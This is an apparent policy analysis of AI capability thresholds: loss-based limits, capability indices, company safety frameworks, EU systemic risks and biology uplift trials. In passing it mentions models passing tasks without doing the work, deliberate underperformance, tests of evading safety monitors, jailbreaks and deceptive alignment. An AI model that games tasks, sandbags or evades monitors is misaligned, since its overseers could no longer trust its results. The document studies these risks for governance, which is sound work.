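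The proposal is about slowing development and is unrelated to the EU label, but a regulator could use the same measure to compare generations of models. OpenAI published results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all on the same text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. A benchmark on which the leading models had already reached 95% could not have shown such a change.

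Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as a limit, arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, and that a limit on it would push companies to rely more on that later training.

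Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but they are 22 points apart on Anthropic's version of the index. They are about 18 points apart on the public index, so the gap does not depend on Anthropic's version. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

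Other models show the same pattern. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

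Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability score suits the EU label better than perplexity, which describes a model before its training is complete, because the label's definition concerns what the finished model can do.

Faisal also relays a disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If the Commission had raised the EU's compute threshold to that figure, as the Joint Research Centre's study of compute recommended, the presumption of high-impact capabilities would not have applied to those models.

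### Uneven abilities

The Epoch index uses item response theory to give each model a single capability score, and it treats any unevenness across tasks as error. So one model with a score of 150 might be equally good at everything, while another with the same score is excellent at code and poor at law.

The time horizon covers a narrower subject, so it obscures less, but it is also weaker evidence of generality. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Results are uneven even within AI research. Newsroom America reported that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon based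 on coding would have suggested far more ability at both tasks.

ADeLe keeps ability scores separate until the last step, when someone must choose how to combine them. Burden and colleagues consider the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. For a model that reaches level 4 in three domains and level 1 in a fourth, these are 3.25, 2.83 and 2.29. With a pass mark of 3, the model passes on the arithmetic mean but fails on the other two, which give more weight to the weak domain. The harmonic mean suits a test of generality, where one serious gap should matter. It would be a poor way to identify dangerous models, because a model that excels at one hazardous task and does poorly at the rest would get a low score.

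Perplexity is an average over text the tester chooses. OpenAI used code, and recent models have had more training on code than older ones, so this choice could exaggerate progress. Ivanov compared results on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and found strong correlations between them. The correlations make the choice of code less worrying, but they don't show which abilities improved.

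### Whether the fixed points stay fixed

Item response theory assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model. This assumption fails when the questions leak into training data. In the invented example above, suppose a leak raises the newer model's result on the hard benchmark from 73% to 88%. The formula would put its capability at 5 instead of 4, and any benchmark linked through that model would look harder than it is.

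A model's score also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Anthropic's version, which includes internal tests, gives o3 a score of 149, while the public version gives it 147. If the threshold were 148, o3 would qualify only on Anthropic's version. A regulator would have to publish its own version and keep it unchanged between updates.

METR's experience shows how hard it is to carry a scale over to new tasks. When it moved to the larger task set in January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too far behind the frontier to matter. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, which is reassuring about those 14 models but not about the rest. An authority that wants to link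 its tests in future should keep working copies of some older models, or get providers to keep them.

ADeLe's rubric can stay the same for years while the language model used as the annotator changes. A newer annotator might rate a question as level 3 that its predecessor rated as level 4, and all later results would shift. A regulator could catch this by having each new annotator re-rate a sample of old questions. Burden and colleagues designed their framework to stay relevant for only about two years.

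Text used to measure perplexity has to stay out of models' training data, and published text seldom does. OpenAI and Anthropic use private data to avoid this problem, but their figures can't be compared as a result. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. The third party would have to keep the dataset secret and replace it from time to time, which would bring back the problem of linking old scores to new ones.

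### How a provider could game them

Companies usually want high scores, but a provider that hopes to avoid the label wants a low one. Perplexity is especially easy to make worse. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but an odd way of dividing text into tokens or a different training objective would be harder to tell apart from ordinary engineering choices. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as it stands, as long as a reasonable third party adjudicates it.

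The Epoch index can score a model from only a few benchmarks. This is convenient for testers, but it would also let a provider submit the ones on which its model does worst, so the authority should choose the benchmarks. The authority can also check whether the results are consistent, since success on hard tasks and failure on easy ones probably indicates a technical fault or deliberate underperformance. ADeLe would make this check more precise because it rates the difficulty of every question.

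Time horizons are harder for a provider to manipulate when METR runs the tests itself and keeps some tasks private, although a run typically takes one to two weeks. Models also find ways to pass tasks without doing the work. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Counting those successes would have made the longest horizons too high.

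### The same score in a later year

If the Commission had set a fixed level of 130 on the Epoch index, the best score when the Act came into force in August 2024, every model from 2026 in the September data would exceed it. The weakest of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scores 142. A fixed level of perplexity would be even less stable, since by Ivanov's figures models at that level would gain about seven points a year.

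Even a scale that measured ability perfectly would not measure danger, because the harm that a model with a score of 130 can do changes as such models get cheaper and defenders adapt.

Time horizons come closest to measuring a capability that someone could misuse, because some of METR's tasks involve cybersecurity. But a 12-hour horizon is calculated from those tasks together with ordinary debugging and machine learning tasks, so it doesn't show that a model can carry out a 12-hour attack. To link a level on any of these scales to a specific danger, someone would have to identify the tasks an attacker needs to complete and test the model on them.

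## Thresholds defined by possible harm, and how their definitions have changed

Some AI companies already tie capability thresholds to specific dangers in their voluntary safety policies. For example, a model crosses a threshold when it could help someone make a biological weapon, regardless of how it compares with other models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

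A harm-based threshold doesn't move when a competitor releases a better model. Any number of models can cross it, and a model that has crossed it remains above it even after stronger models appear. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which harms matter.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks that stem from "high-impact capabilities", a phrase it borrows from the AI Act. The company sets its thresholds by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and working out the minimum capabilities each one requires, rather than by comparing models.

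### The current thresholds

Google DeepMind published its current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting it by August 2026.

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons. They concern uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the other resources they have. The table compares the wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's framework. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

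| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Create "known biological or chemical threats" |
| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" | "Low to medium resourced actors" | A world without generative AI | Cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Not specified | "Create/obtain and deploy" weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
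| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist |

OpenAI's wording refers only to creating a threat, while Anthropic's refers to creating and deploying one. A model that could help a science graduate grow a known pathogen but not spread it might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. For novel weapons, Anthropic requires that a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits weapon-makers. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19.

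The companies differ more on cyberattacks. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The Critical level involves zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can, without human guidance, build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish.

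Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale". The threshold does not require automation, so a model could cross it by making skilled hackers much more effective. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI research if its effect, compared with 2024, is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time between model generations to a fifth of its 2024 length for several months.

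A model reaches Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research when people have used it to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the higher threshold when it can completely replace "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at roughly the same cost.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for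 an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

If automated research tripled the speed of a company's progress, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. Nobody outside Google DeepMind could tell whether the increase was "substantial", the word that company's threshold uses.

### The four risks in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice also sorts dangers by the harm they could do. It lists four systemic risks that providers must always assess, which Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, summarised from the third draft:

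- **Cyber offence:** helping people carry out large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **CBRN:** making it easier for malicious actors to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Harmful manipulation:** helping someone distort people's behaviour in a targeted way that does significant harm on a large scale.
- **Loss of control:** people being unable to oversee and control autonomous models.

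The final Code, published in July 2025, kept these four. It also requires providers to define risk tiers for each one, or other suitable criteria where tiers don't work. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Providers decide what the tiers contain, so a company can use the thresholds from its own safety policy. A provider whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one, so the tiers are revised as models become more capable.

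These duties apply only to models already in the systemic-risk class, so a provider following the Code first compares its model with the most advanced models and then also uses harm-based tiers. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it must still assess cyber offence under the Code. The company says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

### From capability to harm

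Even if a model can guide a biology graduate through growing a dangerous pathogen, large-scale harm follows only if several other conditions hold, and critics can dispute each of them.

Know-how from a model makes mass deaths more likely only if someone wants to cause them and lack of know-how is what stops that person. Very few people want to, and a state weapons programme already employs specialists. But if a model has hundreds of millions of users, only a handful need to be malicious. Developers therefore specify the actor in their threshold definitions, and their choice affects which safeguards make sense. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strong protection against theft at its CBRN threshold, because the groups that would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it.

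The attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A common objection is that written advice solves only the easy part, since growing, stabilising and spreading a pathogen depend on laboratory experience. Anthropic's thresholds partly address this objection by including deployment, and the one for novel weapons mentions formulation and dissemination. But nobody can ethically test the whole process, so a threshold closer to the actual harm is also harder to check. A cyberattacker needs much less equipment, but defenders can respond to a cyberattack. Google DeepMind expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone steals a model that is good at cyberattacks.

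Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by what a model could do without mitigations, because safeguards can be bypassed or removed. Users find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), thieves could steal the model, and anyone can retrain an open-weight one. The company considers safeguards separately when it decides on a release.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, expresses less concern about misuse of hosted models. It argues that small-scale misuse would probably come to light before anything larger, and the company could then withdraw the model. This is fairly convincing for cybercrime, where attacks are frequent, but less so for biology, where the first successful attack might be large. The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models.

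Finally, the attacker must not be able to get equally good help elsewhere. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind regards its own release as less likely to add much risk. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company reasons this way, all of them can release dangerous models and each can say it made little difference. Anthropic also allows this argument, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any risk report in which the argument plays a major role.

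Invented numbers can illustrate how much depends on these other conditions. Suppose 50 people a year would attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The model raises that chance to 1 in 500, and safeguards stop nine in ten of the people who try to use it.

| Situation | Expected attacks a year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 50 × 1/10,000 = 0.005 | 200 years |
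| Model without safeguards | 50 × 1/500 = 0.1 | 10 years |
| Model with safeguards | 5 × 1/500 + 45 × 1/10,000 = 0.0145 | 70 years |

A capability test provides evidence only about the 1 in 500 figure. If five people a year attempted an attack instead of 50, every result in the table would fall tenfold, even though the model would be the same. Crossing a threshold is therefore a strong reason to add safeguards and investigate the other conditions, but it does not measure the risk.

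### Two triggers instead of one

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the plan for a combined benchmark score, argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. The study proposes a "dual-trigger" system, in which a regulator would classify models using a general capability score together with safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour.

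The AI Luminate benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard and measures how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time.

To keep costs down, Vanschoren divides the testing into two tiers. Every general-purpose model gets a cheap capability test and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a minimum, or that are meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, also get targeted safety tests, for instance on weapons or hacking. Other models are generally exempt from this second tier.

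Vanschoren refers to a "combination" of capability and harmful tendencies without specifying whether a model must cross both thresholds or only one. The difference matters when a model crosses only one. Suppose a developer trains a mid-range model on a large amount of microbiology. The model scores 0.60 on the combined benchmark formula, well below the 0.993 scored by GPT-4o, the reference model. But it gives harmful answers to 60 of 200 hazardous biology requests, or 30%, and the regulator's limit is 10%.

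| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A model must set off both triggers | No label |
| Either trigger is enough | Label |
| Vanschoren's two tiers, with the minimum set at 0.993 | Probably no label, because the model never takes the biology test |
| Article 51 of the Act as it stands | Label only if the Commission designates the model |

The first tier would exempt a mediocre model with one dangerous speciality before anyone tested it on pathogens. This works against the proposal's own purpose, because safety benchmarks should catch such models. The regulator could fix most of this problem with modest effort by either lowering the minimum or adding a short biology test to the first tier.

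The 30% failure rate would show that the model will answer, but it would not prove that the model was dangerous, because a weak model may answer and get the chemistry wrong. Experts would have to check whether the 60 answers were correct and whether a novice could use them.

The triggers can also disagree in the opposite direction. A leading model might refuse 99% of the same requests but still be able to answer them, and one successful jailbreak would expose that capability. A good result on a safety benchmark is therefore a poor reason to remove a capable model from the class, and the legal definition wouldn't allow it anyway. Safety benchmarks would be more useful for finding models to add, and the Commission could consider their results when it designates individual models.

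### What changed between versions

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their categories several times, while OpenAI made one major revision, in April 2025. Google DeepMind's first categories were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

| Date | Company | Change |
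|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds an AI research threshold; reduces autonomous replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint" |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Adds deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds help for state weapons programmes; splits AI research into two levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Removes persuasion; keeps only the High and Critical levels; creates research categories for less well-understood risks |
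| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation; sharpens its definitions |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Rewrites the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Rewords the AI research threshold |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Adds lower "tracked" levels; merges misalignment with machine-learning research |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Rewords the novel-weapons threshold |
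| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Rewords the AI research threshold again |

Some of these changes came from a better understanding of how harm might happen. Anthropic's first policy treated autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company later said it had wanted a threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and that the level of replication it first considered did not justify those safeguards. Google DeepMind added its tracked levels to cover significant harm a model could cause before reaching the threshold for severe harm.

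OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it decided the category did not meet its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the measures that would replace it, including investigations of influence operations and limits on political campaigning with OpenAI's products. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the change took mass manipulation and disinformation off OpenAI's list of critical risks.

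Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which it still calls exploratory, and the EU Code includes it among the four risks that providers must assess. The companies disagreed about whether this kind of harm belonged in these policies, but they had not found conflicting evidence about what models can do.

Other changes clarified wording that was too ambiguous to apply. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set an AI research threshold at the point where AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling overall progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant overall progress. The two can differ greatly because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

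By July Anthropic had found another ambiguity. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut yearly progress from Anthropic's baseline of ninefold to threefold, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. At threefold a year, the same progress would take two years, so AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it. Yet progress is no faster than before. Version 3.4 does not count this case, because it also requires the pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without much help from AI. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of rapid self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

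The third cause is that models approach the thresholds. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stronger ASL-3 safeguards to a model, Anthropic stopped requiring the ASL-3 security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained that the weapons threat it was concerned about involved many people using an unguarded model, and that such use was more likely to follow a jailbreak than a theft. OpenAI began its current rewrite after its Astra model came close to the Critical cyber threshold.

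These causes are hard to separate. While AI did little research, nobody needed to know exactly what doubling the rate of progress meant. The ambiguity became a problem only when the answer could determine whether a model had crossed the threshold. Revising a definition when a model is close to the threshold therefore does not prove bad faith. But the company gains most from a favourable definition then, so it should have to explain the change in more detail than one made years earlier.

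### The charge of moving the goalposts

Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 drew the sharpest criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

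Anthropic responds that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cautiously agreed that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It added that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic used the new policy and how other companies reacted.

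That dispute is mostly about what a company must do after a model crosses a threshold. A company can weaken those requirements without changing its definition of a dangerous capability, so a regulator that adopted a company's thresholds would need to look at both the definitions and the requirements.

The argument that Anthropic also changed the threshold itself rests on its old threshold for automating entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research, and its remaining AI research threshold is much higher.

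The main duty attached to Anthropic's old threshold survived the policy's rewrite. The company had to make a case that misaligned models would not cause serious harm, and the current policy calls for a similar argument under a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had also begun publishing reports on sabotage risk before the rewrite. This reasonably answers concerns about the safeguards, but it is less helpful to anyone who had used the old threshold to track how capable the models were becoming, because that measurement stopped when its results were starting to become interesting.

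Other evidence suggests that companies don't always move a threshold when a model approaches it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company put Astra above a Critical cyber threshold in September 2026 without having changed the threshold's wording since 2025. Anthropic narrowed its AI research threshold in July, possibly to stay below it, but declared in November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic based this decision on expected progress.

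OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework is harder to judge. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi called the company's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" and argued that a danger that needs a response from society may still need one from the developer. OpenAI still addresses persuasion through product rules, but these have no capability threshold, so the company no longer commits to acting when a model reaches a particular level.

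Changes to threshold definitions attract suspicion partly because the same company can write the threshold, choose the tests and interpret the results. Outsiders then have little to go on except the wording, so every edit looks important. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the latest changes an improvement, but noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

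### Ways to keep a category stable

A company or regulator can define the outcome it wants to prevent and let the tests change. Anthropic has done this since October 2024, when it replaced prespecified tests with a general requirement to show that a model is far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or warn of danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

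Thresholds defined by possible harm leave room for discretion. Competent assessors can disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a novice could now build a weapon, and a developer can find reasons to prefer the more reassuring test. Outside review reduces this problem, but reviewers need time and access to confidential results. Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on its risk reports when its policy requires a full review.

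The outcome also has to be measured against a fixed baseline. If uplift meant improvement over whatever tools people currently have, each new model would make the next one look less dangerous. OpenAI avoids this by comparing against the tools of 2021. But the comparison gets more artificial every year, because testers have to keep the control group from using tools they now use every day.

Anchor tasks provide more concrete continuity. A tester could keep, say, 40 laboratory-planning problems, have specialists solve them once, and give the same problems to every new model under the same conditions. Saturation matters less here than in a ranking, because the tester only needs to know whether a model has passed a fixed level. The tester would have to keep the problems secret, pay experts to mark the answers each time, and guard material that might itself be useful to an attacker. The tasks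 could also stop representing the danger. For example, a set designed around autonomous replication in 2023 would have kept testing for the same level of ability even after Anthropic concluded that this was the wrong level to watch for.

When a definition changes, the developer can apply the old and new versions side by side for a while and publish both results. If Anthropic had done this in February 2026, readers could have seen whether later models crossed the entry-level research threshold. For the AI research threshold, applying both versions mostly means analysing the same data twice, but a new weapons threshold may require another expensive trial with human participants. Somebody also has to decide which result counts during the overlap. Using the stricter result would remove most of the incentive to time a revision for convenience, but it would also delay the benefit of correcting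 a threshold that was too low.

Publishing reasons is the easiest measure, and Anthropic's changelog gives one for most of its revisions, though their quality varies. The July explanation of the AI research threshold describes a situation that would no longer count, so readers can see what changed. In May the company said only that it had reworded the novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", although Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discussed the subject again in August. A useful rule would be to give at least one example, real or invented, that the old and new wordings classify differently. For biological weapons, a detailed example could reveal which steps the company thinks AI has made easier, so the full explanation might have to go to regulators and outside reviewers, with a shorter version for the public.

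## Evidence that a model has crossed a harm-based threshold

Nobody can ethically test the whole path to a biological attack, so assessors have to infer whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold from evidence that is safer to gather. This evidence can support the claim that a model has a capability (rule-in evidence) or that it lacks one (rule-out evidence). Most tests provide much stronger evidence of one kind than of the other.

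### Five kinds of evidence

The table runs from the least direct evidence to the most direct.

| Evidence | What a strong result establishes | What a weak result establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | The model can answer hard questions on the subject | It lacks knowledge that the dangerous task probably requires | Cheap to run, but experts must write the questions and sit the test themselves |
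| Expert probing | Specialists judge particular answers correct and useful | These specialists found nothing in the time they had | Days or weeks of scarce experts' time |
| Agent tasks in realistic settings | The model can do the task in that setting | It failed with those tools and that many attempts | Realistic targets, long runs and secure isolation |
| Controlled trials of uplift | People do better with the model than without it | The help is probably below some limit, for people like the participants | Months of work and many paid participants |
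| Events in the world | A model, or someone using it, succeeded against real obstacles | Almost nothing | The harm itself, and then an investigation |

Which kind of evidence is most direct depends partly on the threshold. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold concerns what a model can do without human guidance, so a realistic agent task tests it more directly than a trial with human users would. For a threshold about helping novices, a trial with human users is the more direct test.

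OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a typical knowledge test, 322 questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and Astra scored 55.8%. This score is good evidence that Astra knows a lot of practical virology, but not that a novice could use that knowledge. A very low score would have been more conclusive, since a model that only guesses at such questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. Knowledge tests were therefore an easy way to show that weak models were below a harm-based threshold. Now that the leading models outscore experts, the tests can't show whether those models have crossed it.

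In expert probing, specialists question a model freely, follow up on its answers and judge whether the advice would work. They can notice problems that a marking scheme misses. When the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra for OpenAI, one answer to a sensitive design task got full marks on both scoring criteria, but SecureBio's experts then raised doubts about its efficiency and reliability, and its practical feasibility remains uncertain. However, the result of probing depends on who does it, and another team can't easily repeat it.

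Agent tasks give the model tools, a target and a goal. A computer can often check the outcome, for instance by verifying that the model retrieved a secret string from a protected machine. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

### Why failures prove less than successes

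Testers can establish that a model is able to break into a well-protected test system by seeing it do so once and confirming that it had no improper help. A failed attempt shows only that the model doesn't succeed every time, and more failures lower the plausible success rate but never bring it to zero.

A simple formula gives the size of the remaining doubt. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

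(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For n = 30, the bound is about 10% (9.5% without the approximation). Thirty consecutive failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds almost one time in ten, and an attacker who made 50 attempts with such a model would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures.

Even these figures are usually too reassuring, because real attempts are not independent. Suppose the 30 attempts were ten at each of three targets, and the model either can or cannot break a given target. The nine repeats at each target then add no information, so the testers have only three independent failures, for which the exact bound is 63%. All 30 attempts may also share one prompt, one set of tools and one time limit. If any of these was a poor choice, it could have caused every failure, and the bound would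 not apply to a user with a better set-up. Refusals are also a problem, because they do not show that the model would have failed the task.

Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's set. With seven independent failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on a model's success rate is still 35%, so this result alone is weak evidence of what either model could do with more attempts.

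Testers can get stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability by giving it a task that is easier than the dangerous one. OpenAI does this for its Critical biology threshold, which includes helping an expert develop a novel threat. In one test, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function, after seeing the results for about half of the variants. It scored 0.40, below the warning level of 0.60. OpenAI reasons that this problem is more constrained than open-ended design, so poor performance suggests that a model can't do the harder work. Astra scored below the warning level on all four tests of this kind.

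The inference is sound if the dangerous work requires the skill being tested and the warning level is set correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that the warning levels for its three new tests were difficult to set. It chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

### Two trials of uplift in biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best public evidence about practical help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading AI models of summer 2025 with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group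 a sample came from.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices who worked only at a computer, answering difficult biology questions or writing code for biological problems, with or without AI.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Setting | Physical laboratory, 39 sessions of four hours | Computer, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
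| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main outcome | Completing a sequence of three laboratory tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of biology tasks |
| Result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without (ratio 0.79) | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

In the laboratory trial, only four people in one group and five in the other succeeded. The interval for AI's effect runs from a large reduction in success to well over a doubling, so the trial did not show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 600 people to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

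Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. The AI group did best in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

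A modest gain on each task can still produce a large gain overall. If a project needed five independent steps and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. The trial showed no such compounding in its three-task sequence, but was too small to rule it out.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect, but they randomly assigned only the 47 participants with a technical background. The other ten alternated between working with AI and without it. On three of the four question sets with expert results, novices with AI beat experts without it. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may partly explain this result.

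### Why the screen and the laboratory disagree

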